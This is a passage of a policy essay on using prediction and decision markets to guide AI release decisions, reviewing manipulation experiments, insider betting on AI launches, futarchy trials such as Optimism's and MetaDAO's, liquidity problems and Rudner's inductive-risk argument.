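Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the largest such experiment on Manifold, the play-money site. They chose 817 markets on subjects such as elections, wars and AI, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. They bet "yes" in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bet "no" in another until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They only used markets where moving the price that far would cost no more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth about $2.

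The bets opened a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had not fully corrected the prices.

Some markets recovered much better than others:

| Type of market | Share of the gap that closed in a week |
|---|---|
| Same question also on the forecasting site Metaculus | 47% |
| Not on Metaculus | 23% |
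| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% |
| No trading in the previous 24 hours | 19% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the usual 5% level, but all three differences fit Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation. Traders who aren't sure of the answer treat the price as evidence, so they partly believe a false price. A forecast on another site gives them other evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, prices didn't recover at all when traders fully adopted the market's estimate.

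This is a problem for a market on an unreleased model, because outsiders would have little besides the price to learn from. A company could help by publishing an expert panel's forecast next to the price.

Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, this time pushing prices by 4 points. Prices again recovered only partly over the following week. Recovery may have been faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

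The experiment does not refute Hanson and Oprea's model, in which traders know that somebody may be manipulating the price. Manifold's users had no reason to suspect manipulation, whereas everyone in a release market would know that the company wanted a low price. However, Rasooly and Rozzi made only one small bet per market, while a company with $100 million at stake could keep betting for weeks.

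### Traders with a lot of money

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a persistent manipulator. They put 100 well-informed traders in an election market with one "whale", a very rich trader who overvalued one side by 10 percentage points and never learned better. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. Their mathematical analysis gives a simple rule for where the price settles:

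Error in the price = whale's share of the money × error in the whale's valuation

A whale with 40% of the money would therefore shift the price by 4 points. This follows from the same money-weighted average of beliefs that Wolfers and Zitzewitz derived.

If the rule also holds for rare events, it is much easier to block a safe release than to get a dangerous one approved. A manager who wants to lower the price from 10 cents to 3 cents would need 70% of the money, because they can at most trade as if the risk were zero. A competitor who wants to raise it from 0.5 cents to 3 cents would need only 2.5%, because they can trade as if an incident were certain.

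Well-informed traders made more money when a whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. But Smart and colleagues gave every trader a new, fairly reliable signal about the truth each round. The error lasted longer when traders were slow to act on these signals, and prices became unstable when traders copied the market completely. People outside an AI company get no regular signal about its unreleased models, so the 40% threshold is probably too optimistic for a release market.

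It can also be hard to tell a manipulator from someone with good judgment. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who used the betting site Polymarket to bet $45 million on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. The bet temporarily raised Trump's odds, but Trump did win, so a rule that stopped the trader would have made the forecast worse.

### Changing what a contract measures

A trader can also change the outcome rather than the contract's price. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin was worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. Anyone who held the contract could profit by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds if the start and end prices were close enough for a small price increase to decide the result.

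Dai, Jia and Yu examined 16,073 of these contracts in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on the largest Bitcoin exchange rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds. Part of the resulting price change then reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted.

Dai and colleagues flagged as suspicious the 10% of periods with the largest final burst of trading relative to the rest of the period. When the burst went against a side that bettors had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. The researchers estimate that 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods, mostly from ordinary bettors. The same accounts roughly broke even the rest of the time.

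The evidence for the $8.2 million figure is weaker than the evidence that manipulation took place. Dai and colleagues counted an account as a manipulator if it traded in at least five suspicious periods and made at least $2,000 from them. That rule would also include some traders who were just lucky.

A rule change in August provided a better test. Polymarket began to settle the contracts on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. In the weeks before the change, sides that looked nearly certain to win lost 27% of the time when a burst went against them. Afterwards they lost 2.5% of the time, close to the normal rate of 2%. For the accounts that Dai and colleagues had identified before the change, profits from suspicious periods fell from $7.4 million to $8,000, although they would also have fallen if those traders had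 only been lucky the first time.

A longer contract period also helped. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but late trading rose by only about 7% at the close, and prices did not reverse afterwards.

A safety test on a single day has the same weakness as a Bitcoin price at a single moment. A model with a true failure rate of 6% has a 44% chance of passing a test that allows at most five failures in 100 prompts. If staff can run the test three times with new prompts and report the best result, the chance rises above 80%. Counting all 300 prompts together, with a limit of 15 failures, would reduce it to below 30%.

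Incident counts have a similar problem near a cutoff. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a public database lists at least 50 incidents by the end of the year, and the count on the last day is 48. Someone with 100,000 contracts could gain $100,000 by filing two false reports. Someone on the other side could win by persuading a company to file two real reports a day late. If the contract instead paid 1 cent per incident, up to $1, the two false reports would be worth only $2,000.

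The comparison with Bitcoin understates the risk in one respect, because a Bitcoin manipulator gains only from the contract, while an AI company also gains from the release. The company would benefit from making incidents harder to report even if none of its staff had placed a bet. Someone who has bet on an incident might also cause one, and no averaging rule can prevent that.

### Insider bets on AI releases

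Some bets on AI releases already look like the work of insiders. In December 2025, The Information reported that a few Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them.

Two months later WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the data company Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023. Many of the positions depended on when OpenAI released products. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome.

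The dismissal is the only confirmed case here. Unusual Whales judged the accounts by factors such as age, trading history and bet size, and some may have belonged to outsiders who guessed well.

Evidence from markets on other subjects makes insider trading on releases more plausible. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers all 435,672 markets that Polymarket had settled by mid-March 2026. Bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less won 14% of the time overall but 52% in markets about military action. The Collective warns that such bets can also succeed because the public misjudged an event, as it did with Trump's victory in 2024.

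The Collective thinks insider risk is highest when a small group decides on behalf of an institution, because the people who advise on the decision or carry it out also know about it. AI releases fit this description, since a few leaders decide on them but engineers, testers and marketing staff have to prepare for them.

Narrow questions also make inside knowledge more valuable. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the Collective found that winning $1,000 bets that an attack would happen on a particular day made an average profit of $9,000, compared with $1,325 for bets on a period of more than a week. Insiders would therefore be less tempted to bet on whether a model will come out this quarter than on whether it will come out on Thursday.

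A board needs to know how likely an incident is, and has little use for a forecast of a release date it sets itself. The staff who tested the model have the best evidence about incidents, but OpenAI's policy forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. A public market on incidents would therefore either lack the testers' evidence or reward them for breaking the rules. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that betting sites have courted insiders because insiders' trades provide a "signal", but that employers are less happy about it.

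The employers' concerns are reasonable. Outsiders who keep losing to insiders may stop betting, and a sudden bet can reveal a company's plans. Staff, like the tester in the earlier example, could also profit by hiding a dangerous flaw until after the launch, but a company needs its testers to report flaws immediately.

Decision makers have an even worse incentive. Suppose a director owns 100,000 "incident if released" contracts, bought at 2 cents each, and then learns that the true risk is 20%. If the board holds the model, the director gets $2,000 back. If the board releases it, the contracts are worth $20,000 on average. The director therefore expects to gain $18,000 if the board votes for release, even though the model is ten times as dangerous as traders think.

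Hanson would let decision makers trade, but for AI releases it seems safer to ban anyone with a vote from trading and publish their evidence instead. That gets the information to traders without giving directors a financial interest in an incident.

### Proposals designed to win approval

Whoever writes a proposal can also manipulate the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes several ways to do this in organizations that let a market approve spending. In its examples, an organization issues a token, and a proposal passes if traders think the token will be worth at least 2% more with the proposal than without it.

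In one example, a proposer asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost $180,000 to deliver. The proposer can skip the work and buy tokens to keep the price high enough, overpaying by 3 cents for each one. If sceptical traders sell 4 million tokens, manipulating the price costs $120,000, which is less than doing the work. If they sell 10 million, it would cost $300,000, so the proposer does the work.

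A product team could treat safety measures the same way. It might promise a better misuse filter to get a release approved, then build the filter only if traders seemed doubtful. The company could prevent this by requiring a working filter before the market opens.

Another tactic is to make the alternative worse. A team might announce that if the company holds the model, its safety engineers will move to another project. If that raises the "incident if held" price from 0.5 cents to 3 cents, releasing the model at a 2% risk looks safer than holding it. A board that released the model for this reason would be giving in to a threat, even though the traders' forecasts were correct.

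The post concludes that somebody has to screen proposals for such tricks. But reviewers could approve bad proposals of their own and block other people's proposals. One reader replied that the problem may be mostly theoretical, because traders would expect one successful abuse to lead to more, and the token's price would therefore fall by far more than the amount at stake. That might protect an organization whose traders own its tokens, but people betting on AI incidents have no similar reason to defend the company's future.

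### Defences and what they cost

Position limits, which cap how much each person can bet, are the most obvious defence against rich manipulators. Smart and colleagues favour considering them for election markets and cite the American site PredictIt, which had a $3,500 limit. At that limit, the manager who wanted to lower the incident price would need four accounts. The 13 new accounts that bet on OpenAI's browser suggest that opening several accounts isn't very hard unless the market checks identities.

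No reasonable limit would stop the competitor who needs only $254 to block a safe release. A better protection is to make a high price trigger a quick review by outside assessors instead of an automatic delay. A false alarm would then delay the release by a few days, and the assessors could see the test results that traders can't.

Hanson wants insiders to disclose their trades, which would let other traders discount bets by the company's managers. But managers can trade through friends, and some traders may follow the managers because they assume insiders know best. Disclosure would also discourage junior employees from betting against their bosses.

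Averaging worked very well for the Bitcoin contracts, where it applied to the measured outcome, but it would do less for the price of a thinly traded contract. On Manifold, the average gap was still about 7.5 points a week after the bets, so a one-week average would have kept at least three-quarters of the effect of a single push to the price at the start of the week. A longer averaging window can also worsen decision selection bias.

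Dai and colleagues suggest closing the market at a random time as another way to stop last-minute price manipulation. This suits a contract on Bitcoin, but in a decision market a random close can force a choice while prices are still biased, as in the coin example.

Internal markets with play money avoid part of the insider problem. Testers can use confidential evidence without breaking company policy, and nobody makes enough from a bet to justify hiding a flaw. The company could offer small prizes or publish a ranking of the best forecasters. The Manifold experiments suggest that real money would not make prices much harder to manipulate.

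However, play money also lets anyone whose bonus depends on the launch manipulate the price without losing money of their own. If every employee gets the same budget and 30% of them bet as if there were no risk, Smart and colleagues' rule implies that a true risk of 10% would appear as 7%. The company could exclude those employees or give testers larger budgets. Someone with no stake in the launch would have to make either choice, because a manager who wanted the launch could bias the price by choosing the traders or setting their budgets.

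## Thin trading and the results of real trials

A market is liquid when people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. With an automated market maker, liquidity depends on b, the number the sponsor chooses. Suppose "incident" contracts cost 2 cents and someone spends $100 on them. The price rises to 2.1 cents if b is $100,000, to 3 cents if b is $10,000, and to 11 cents if b is $1,000.

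Without a market maker, traders may have to wait for somebody to accept their offer, as Hanson explained in an interview for the Cato Institute. Often nobody does. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers 729,133 markets on Polymarket, about 16% of which had no trades during the study period.

### Why few people would bet on a release

Company rules may stop the staff who know an unreleased model best from betting on it, and outsiders can't try the model before they bet. Refunds also reduce the reward for research. If the company releases half of its models, research on what happens after a release is worth half as much to a trader as in an ordinary market.

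Asterisk found a few dozen AI markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, with $25 million in total trading. Most took bets on which company would have the best model on a certain date. According to Asterisk, the markets are too low in quality to help anyone make a decision.

Public health questions, which resemble AI incidents more closely, have attracted even less money. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level in late December, and cases did pass it. Events given a 3% chance should happen occasionally, but Asterisk counts several big misses in these markets.

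### Why a tiny risk can cost 4 cents

As an earlier example showed, traders may leave a wrong price alone if a savings account pays more than correcting it. This sets a floor under the price of a small risk. At 4% interest, a trader who is certain that no incident will happen within a year will pay at most $1 divided by 1.04, or about 96 cents, for a "no incident" contract. The two contracts together cost $1, so this trader won't push the price of an "incident" contract below about 4 cents.

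More generally, if a trader believes the risk is p, the interest rate is r and the contract pays after t years:

Highest price at which they buy "incident" = p / (1 + r)^t

Lowest price at which they sell "incident" = 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + r)^t

Between these two prices the trader does better to leave the money in the bank. At 4% interest, the ranges in which they do nothing are:

| Time until the contract pays | Trader believes the risk is 0.5% | Trader believes the risk is 2% |
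|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.5 to 0.8 cents | 2.0 to 2.3 cents |
| One year | 0.5 to 4.3 cents | 1.9 to 5.8 cents |
| Three years | 0.4 to 11.5 cents | 1.8 to 12.9 cents |

These are the two risks in the release example, and over one year their ranges overlap. "Incident if released" could cost 2 cents and "incident if held" 4 cents, the reverse of their true order. A trader who knew both risks exactly would still earn more from a savings account than from correcting the prices. They might correct them anyway if they expected others to do the same soon, since they could then sell early, but in a thin market they have little reason to expect that.

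A bigger subsidy doesn't solve this. The trader who corrected a 2-cent price in an earlier example had to put up $13,863 for an expected profit of about $82. The bank would pay them $555 in interest on that money over a year. Making b a hundred times larger multiplies all three figures by 100, so the bank is still the better choice.

Another problem with contracts on catastrophes is that the winners may never collect. Extinction is the extreme case, but a smaller disaster could also bankrupt the exchange. If a trader puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and expects to collect only one time in four if it happens, a contract that pays $1 is worth half a cent to them. Sellers may also care little about losing money that would be worth much less after a catastrophe. Both effects push the price down, while the interest problem can hold it up, and a board could not tell which error was larger.

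### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to pay interest on the money traders stake. If the exchange pays the same 4% as the bank, the gap between the buying and selling prices disappears. The exchange can earn that interest by holding the stakes in safe bonds, so this need not cost the sponsor much. Hanson's proposal to settle bets in index fund shares has a similar effect. Traders would still worry that the exchange might collapse and lose their money. If they put the chance of that at 1%, even those certain that no incident will happen won't push the price below 1 cent.

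Once stakes earn interest, sponsors can use subsidies to attract research. In an early attempt described on the blog Bayesian Investor, the blogger paid for an automated market maker on contracts about the consequences of the 2008 American presidential election. The blogger doubted that the contracts had yet drawn enough trading to be informative, though trading was increasing. Presidential elections interest far more people than one company's choice of launch date, so a company should expect to pay more.

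Betting on near-term indicators avoids much of the delay. For example, traders could bet on whether outside testers will get past a model's misuse filter in the first month after release. Suppose they put the chance at 20%. A panel of experts then estimates that a serious incident will follow 9% of the time if the testers succeed and 0.25% of the time if they fail. The overall risk is 20% of 9% plus 80% of 0.25%, or 2%. Traders would soon learn whether they were right about the filter, but the panel's 9% estimate, which accounts for most of the overall risk, could not be checked quickly.

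A sponsor can also ask many questions and settle only a few. Suppose a company has 200 questions about how its model would behave in realistic trials, and each trial costs $50,000, or $10 million for all of them. The company could instead pick 10 questions at random, run those trials for $500,000, and multiply the winnings and losses on them by 20. Traders' expected reward for studying any question would then be the same as if the company planned to settle all 200. This uses the same mathematics as Chen and colleagues' random decisions, but the random draw only determines which tests to run, so nobody has to release a dangerous model. However, traders need deposits large enough to cover losses 20 times as big.

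### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign and counted how many predicted the outcome better than chance. On PredictIt, which had little trading and let each person stake at most $850 on a contract, 93% of markets did. The share was 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the largest of the three.

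In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman said that calibration is the right measure and that Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" by it. His choice of measure is reasonable. If 100 contracts cost 70 cents each and 70 of the events happen, the prices are perfectly calibrated, even though 30 of the markets favored the wrong outcome. The exchanges also listed different questions, and a site with more close races will favor the wrong outcome more often.

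Clinton replied that accuracy wasn't the main point. He and Huang had also found that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and that the daily price changes were largely unrelated. If a candidate's contract costs 52 cents on one exchange and 60 cents on another, someone can buy "yes" on the first and "no" on the second for 92 cents in total and collect $1 whoever wins. Opportunities like this peaked in the two weeks before the election, when traders had the most information. Fees and limits on stakes explain some of them. Even so, if traders don't take sure profits on a presidential election, a board can't assume they will correct an error of 1.5 cents on an unreleased model.

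Comparing forecasts of the same race gives a different ranking. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses Brier scores, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score in the 2024 national race |
|---|---|
| Four markets without limits on stakes, including Kalshi | 0.166 to 0.185 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 |
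| Three models based on polls | 0.241 to 0.252 |

This is weaker evidence for large markets than it looks, because it concerns a single outcome. Donald Trump won, so forecasters who gave him a higher probability scored better, whether or not they had good reasons. Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in all seven battleground states, but those states tend to vote the same way in a given year.

Crane and Strumpf's results for the House of Representatives matter more for AI releases. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Kalshi scored 0.241, hardly better than calling every race a coin toss. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight did better, at 0.192, and a trader who bet according to its model would have made money.

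The small markets may have done so badly because traders who want to make money have little reason to study a $10,000 market. Crane and Strumpf conclude that accuracy depends on such traders rather than on a representative crowd. In Kalshi's trading records, people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their bets were unrelated to the politics of the places they lived, whereas casual traders' bets followed local politics.

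Small markets can also copy larger ones. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared nine betting platforms and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery, the process by which new information enters prices, to Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair. A market on a company's own release would have no larger market to copy.

Asterisk's review, which covers more subjects, compared trading volume with accuracy on Kalshi and Polymarket between January 2024 and March 2026. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but there was no significant relationship among shorter ones. The first finding is encouraging for questions about AI incidents, which would run for months, but popular questions may also be easier to forecast.

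### Volume that isn't real

Reported volume can be a poor guide to liquidity because of wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Beyoud (2025), in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*, reports an estimate by Columbia University researchers that wash trading made up 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years. The share was 45% for sports and 17% for elections. It reached about 60% in December 2024 and fell to 5% the following May. The researchers suspect that many wash traders hoped to qualify for a free digital token that Polymarket might give to active users.

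The estimates depend heavily on the method. The Columbia team looked for groups of accounts that traded mostly with each other. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies that method to markets on whether something will happen by a deadline and flags 13.8% of the shares traded. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only accounts that traded directly with themselves or immediately reversed a trade, and finds a median of 0.97% across 600 markets, which it treats as a lower bound.

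A company that sponsors a market should therefore give little weight to the total traded. It would learn more from how far a $1,000 bet moves the price. It should also avoid rewarding people for the number of trades they make, since that encourages wash trading.

### What people have used prediction markets for

Asterisk judged that only 6,797 of about 194,000 prediction markets could be useful to someone other than the bettors. About 90% of Kalshi's volume came from sports. Trading in the useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and had fallen to about $466 million by early 2026. The useful markets' accuracy stopped improving in early 2025.

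Risk monitoring did best. Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on risks such as military strikes, bank failures and disease outbreaks, with a median volume of $82,000. Shipping companies and energy traders could use the prices during the 2026 Iran war. But these markets tracked risks that were already in the news, because a story has to be large before it attracts enough bettors. This is a serious limitation for a board, which wants to learn about dangers before a release, when they are not yet in the news.

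Other popular markets added less. Interest rates accounted for 85% of the trading in markets that help people interpret economic news, and financial futures already provide interest rate forecasts. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for over a decade and has tried conditional questions about policies, but these have had little effect on institutions. Asterisk's reviewer used to work at Metaculus and now runs FutureSearch, which competes with these markets. The reviewer describes themselves as a long-standing optimist about prediction markets, which makes the disappointing verdict more credible.

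### Choosing which experiments to repeat

The most careful trial of a decision market so far concerned psychology and other social sciences, where many published results don't replicate when other researchers repeat the experiment. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 social scientists $50 each to bet on whether 41 published findings would replicate. They made 4,412 trades.

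The traders knew in advance that the organizers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17. Because each of those 17 had only a 2-in-17 chance of selection, the organizers multiplied the payoffs on the two they drew by 8.5. This put Chen and colleagues' theory into practice, which was easy because repeating an unpromising experiment harms nobody.

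Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices held up, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. The average price of the 26 selected studies implied that 58.5% would hold up, and 54% did. Holzmeister and colleagues call the link between prices and results "suggestive" because it fell short of the strict standard they had set beforehand. They compared high-priced studies with low-priced ones, so the trial shows that the prices contained information, but not that a market chooses better than a committee.

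A few thousand dollars was enough here because the traders were specialists, could read the original papers, and had detailed plans for the new experiments. A company could give outside testers similar material. But repeating a study doesn't change whether its finding is true, so the organizers didn't have to separate a conditional forecast from a causal effect.

### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism, an organization that runs blockchain networks, tested futarchy on a decision that was supposed to change the outcome. In early 2025 it asked forecasters to predict how much each of 22 projects would grow if it received a grant, according to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. (Weidener and Shilina count 23 in *Futarchy in decentralized science*.) Optimism measured growth as the rise over 84 days in the value of assets users had deposited with the project on its networks. The five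 projects with the highest forecasts each received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens.

The forecasters used play money. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots from the sign-ups, and the remaining 430 people made 5,898 trades. Optimism's Grants Council, a committee that normally awards such grants, separately chose five projects from the same list. The forecasters and the council both picked Rocket Pool and SuperForm.

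The five projects the forecasters chose gained about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's five. Nearly all of this difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The forecasters also chose the worst performer in either group. The lists differed by only three projects, so one vote on the council could have erased most of the gap.

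The forecasts were poor. Forecasters expected the five winners to gain about $239 million in total, but they gained about $31 million. Rocket Pool came first with a forecast of $59 million and gained nothing. Optimism suspects that play money gave people no reason to avoid inflated predictions, and that some of them wanted particular projects to win. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) uses an experiment from more than 20 years ago to argue that markets don't need real money. The contest can't settle this because it had no real-money group for comparison.

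A commenter on Optimism's forum, writing from the council's side, argued that the council made a poor control group because it had received little more than a list of names and one participant had left some votes blank. Optimism answered that the council had been free to run its usual application process. Both agreed that the council's strength is examining detailed plans, which this contest hardly tested.

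Optimism then checked whether the grants had any effect. The projects in fifth and sixth place had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant, so comparing projects near the cutoff is close to running a randomized experiment. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* reports an apparent increase in deposits from the grants, but the effect is no longer statistically significant after accounting for how fast each project was already growing. The forecasters may have picked projects that would have grown anyway. A board could make the same mistake if traders forecast few incidents for a model that would be safe under either option.

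The Uniswap Foundation, which had helped with Optimism's contest, ran a version with real money that summer. It offered a first grant of $100,000 to one of four lending services, chosen after less than a week of trading. Forecasters traded $70,000 and chose Morpho, whose average deposits over 30 days rose by $207 million (Walsh, 2025, *Uniswap Foundation Ecosystem Update*). Walsh doesn't compare this rise with the results of the other three candidates or with what forecasters had predicted. The foundation also paid for other campaigns to attract deposits to the same network that year, so the rise is weak evidence of how good the choice was.

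### MetaDAO's binding markets

MetaDAO has the longest record of using markets to make real decisions. It serves organizations that issue digital tokens, and it measures outcomes by the token's price. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO* reports that traders had decided 96 proposals for 14 organizations since November 2023. According to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 organizations by October 2026.

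Trading on each proposal lasts three days, and the proposal passes if the token's average price is sufficiently higher in the approval market than in the rejection market. To avoid thin trading, the organization funds these two markets with half of the money that normally supports trading in its token.

In October 2025 traders rejected a plan to sell $6 million of MetaDAO's own tokens to two investment firms at a discount of 30% or more. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reported about $878,800 of trading on the plan. In June 2026 Solana Compass reported $647,450 of trading on a proposal to buy out holders of the ZKFG token. The token traded at 16.14 cents in the approval market and 15.45 cents in the rejection market, a gap of about 4.5%, and the buyout went ahead.

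These markets can attract money and produce binding decisions. It is harder to tell whether the decisions are good, because nobody sees what the token would have been worth under the other option. Both decisions were also unusually easy to judge by the token's price. Issuing about 8% more tokens at a 35% discount costs existing holders roughly 2.5% of their value unless the new investors bring something useful, and a buyout largely determines what holders receive.

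Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* points out that the method only suits decisions big enough to move the token's price, and mentions a required price gap of 3%. An AI company that used its share price this way would miss most release risks. In the release example, with an incident costing $60 billion, releasing now adds $0.9 billion of expected loss. That is less than 0.2% of the value of a $500 billion company, even if the company paid for all the damage, and other people would usually bear much of it.

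Weidener and Shilina tested futarchy on past decisions by VitaDAO, which funds biomedical research, and found that it would have produced the same decision every time. But they ran no market. They estimated each option's value themselves, already knowing what VitaDAO had decided, so the match is not evidence that traders would have chosen well.

### A market for AI safety research

In October 2025 Geodesic, a new AI safety organization, used markets on Manifold to choose research projects for a training programme in Cambridge. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* lists nine proposals in three groups, and the organization promised to run the one with the best forecasts in each group. Anyone could trade with play money, including the researchers who would supervise the projects.

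Research has no obvious outcome measure, so Geodesic averaged several near-term indicators. They included whether the team would publish a paper within nine months, whether a leading conference would accept it, and whether a post about it would get at least 50 upvotes on the forum LessWrong. One reader warned that such targets could encourage people to chase upvotes, but Geodesic thought the risk was small with only nine proposals.

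Even these indicators are slow. The projects started in December 2025, and whether a paper gets 10 citations within a year may not be known until September 2027. It will also be hard to tell whether the traders chose well, because Geodesic did not plan to run the rejected projects. Geodesic declined a suggestion to make some choices at random, arguing that the options were similar and that the people with inside knowledge were trading.

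### Laboratory trials

A laboratory experiment can avoid the problem of missing comparisons because the experimenter knows the right answer. In a 2026 experiment at Chapman University, participants traded in a conditional market through Hanson's automated market maker and could deliberately influence which option won. The experimenter divided clues among them, each ruling out a possibility, so that together they could work out the truth. The experiment tested whether the group made the best decision, not whether its prices were accurate.

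In some sessions the participants coordinated perfectly and chose the best option, but in others they failed to coordinate, and the task proved mentally demanding. Conditions were favourable because every trader was informed. Uninformed traders were left for later sessions, so the experiment does not yet show how well a decision market works with a public crowd.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* reports online experiments in which how much people manipulated the market depended on how simple it was. A release market with two options and few traders would be about as simple as such a market can be.

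### How close the trials come to a release decision

| Feature of a release decision | Trials that had it |
|---|---|
| The decision may change the outcome | Optimism, Uniswap, MetaDAO, Geodesic |
| People with an interest in the choice can trade | Optimism, MetaDAO, Geodesic |
| Traders hold private evidence | Chapman by design; probably Geodesic |
| The organization can check the forecast against a known right answer | Chapman only, and a release decision lacks this |
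| The worst outcome is rare | None |
| A mistake could seriously harm people outside the organization | None |

The missing test of rare outcomes would be difficult to run. Twenty-six results were enough to test the replication market because about half of the studies succeeded. If a company released 26 models and each carried a 2% risk of a serious incident, there would be a 59% chance of no incidents. With a 0.5% risk, the chance would be 88%, so a record without incidents would hardly help the board tell which forecast had been right.

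A company could still run a more relevant trial than any of these by asking about common problems. Suppose it releases ten models a year and opens 20 advisory markets on each, with questions such as whether testers will get past a filter or whether the company will have to restrict the model within a month. If such events happen 20% of the time, about 40 of the 200 forecast in the first year would occur. That would be enough to roughly check the markets' calibration and compare their forecasts with an expert panel's on the same questions.

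## Whether forecasts can be free of value judgments

Separating facts from values works only if forecasters can do their part without deciding how much anything matters. Many philosophers of science doubt that this is possible when research has practical consequences. Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a factual claim. How bad such an error would be depends on values.

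### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known version of the argument. It has three premises:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.

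Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgments as scientists, not only as citizens, because they must decide how much evidence is enough. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a significance level, which sets how often they will report an effect when there is none.

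Rudner's argument is better than the older ones he sets aside, such as that scientists choose their topics or have personal biases. Defenders of value-free science could reply to those that choosing a topic comes before the research and that bias is a failing. Rudner's argument applies even to an unbiased scientist who makes no mistakes.

AI testers also make a value judgment when they decide how much evidence a claim needs. A tester who reports that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen has decided that the evidence is good enough for that claim. The same amount of testing might be plenty for a claim about the model's spelling, where a mistake would do less harm.

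### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejects the first premise. In his example, tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not for vaccinating children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will therefore give bad advice to either the vet or the doctor. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the vet and the doctor can each apply their own standard.

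The two directors in the release example could both use a 2% forecast in the same way.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities and looked nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving them a probability.

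### What a score or a price can settle

Scoring rules offer a more practical answer to Rudner. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an incident is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. On Rudner's view, the forecaster has to decide when the evidence for one figure is good enough. Under the Brier score, the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating 2%, whether an incident would kill 20 people or 2,000, and doesn't have to accept either figure.

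Market prices work similarly. A trader who would pay up to 2 cents for an "incident" contract can decide whether it is worth its price without deciding whether the evidence is sufficient.

So Rudner's argument doesn't show that a forecaster needs to know the stakes to state an honest probability. But several other value judgments remain even when forecasts are scored.

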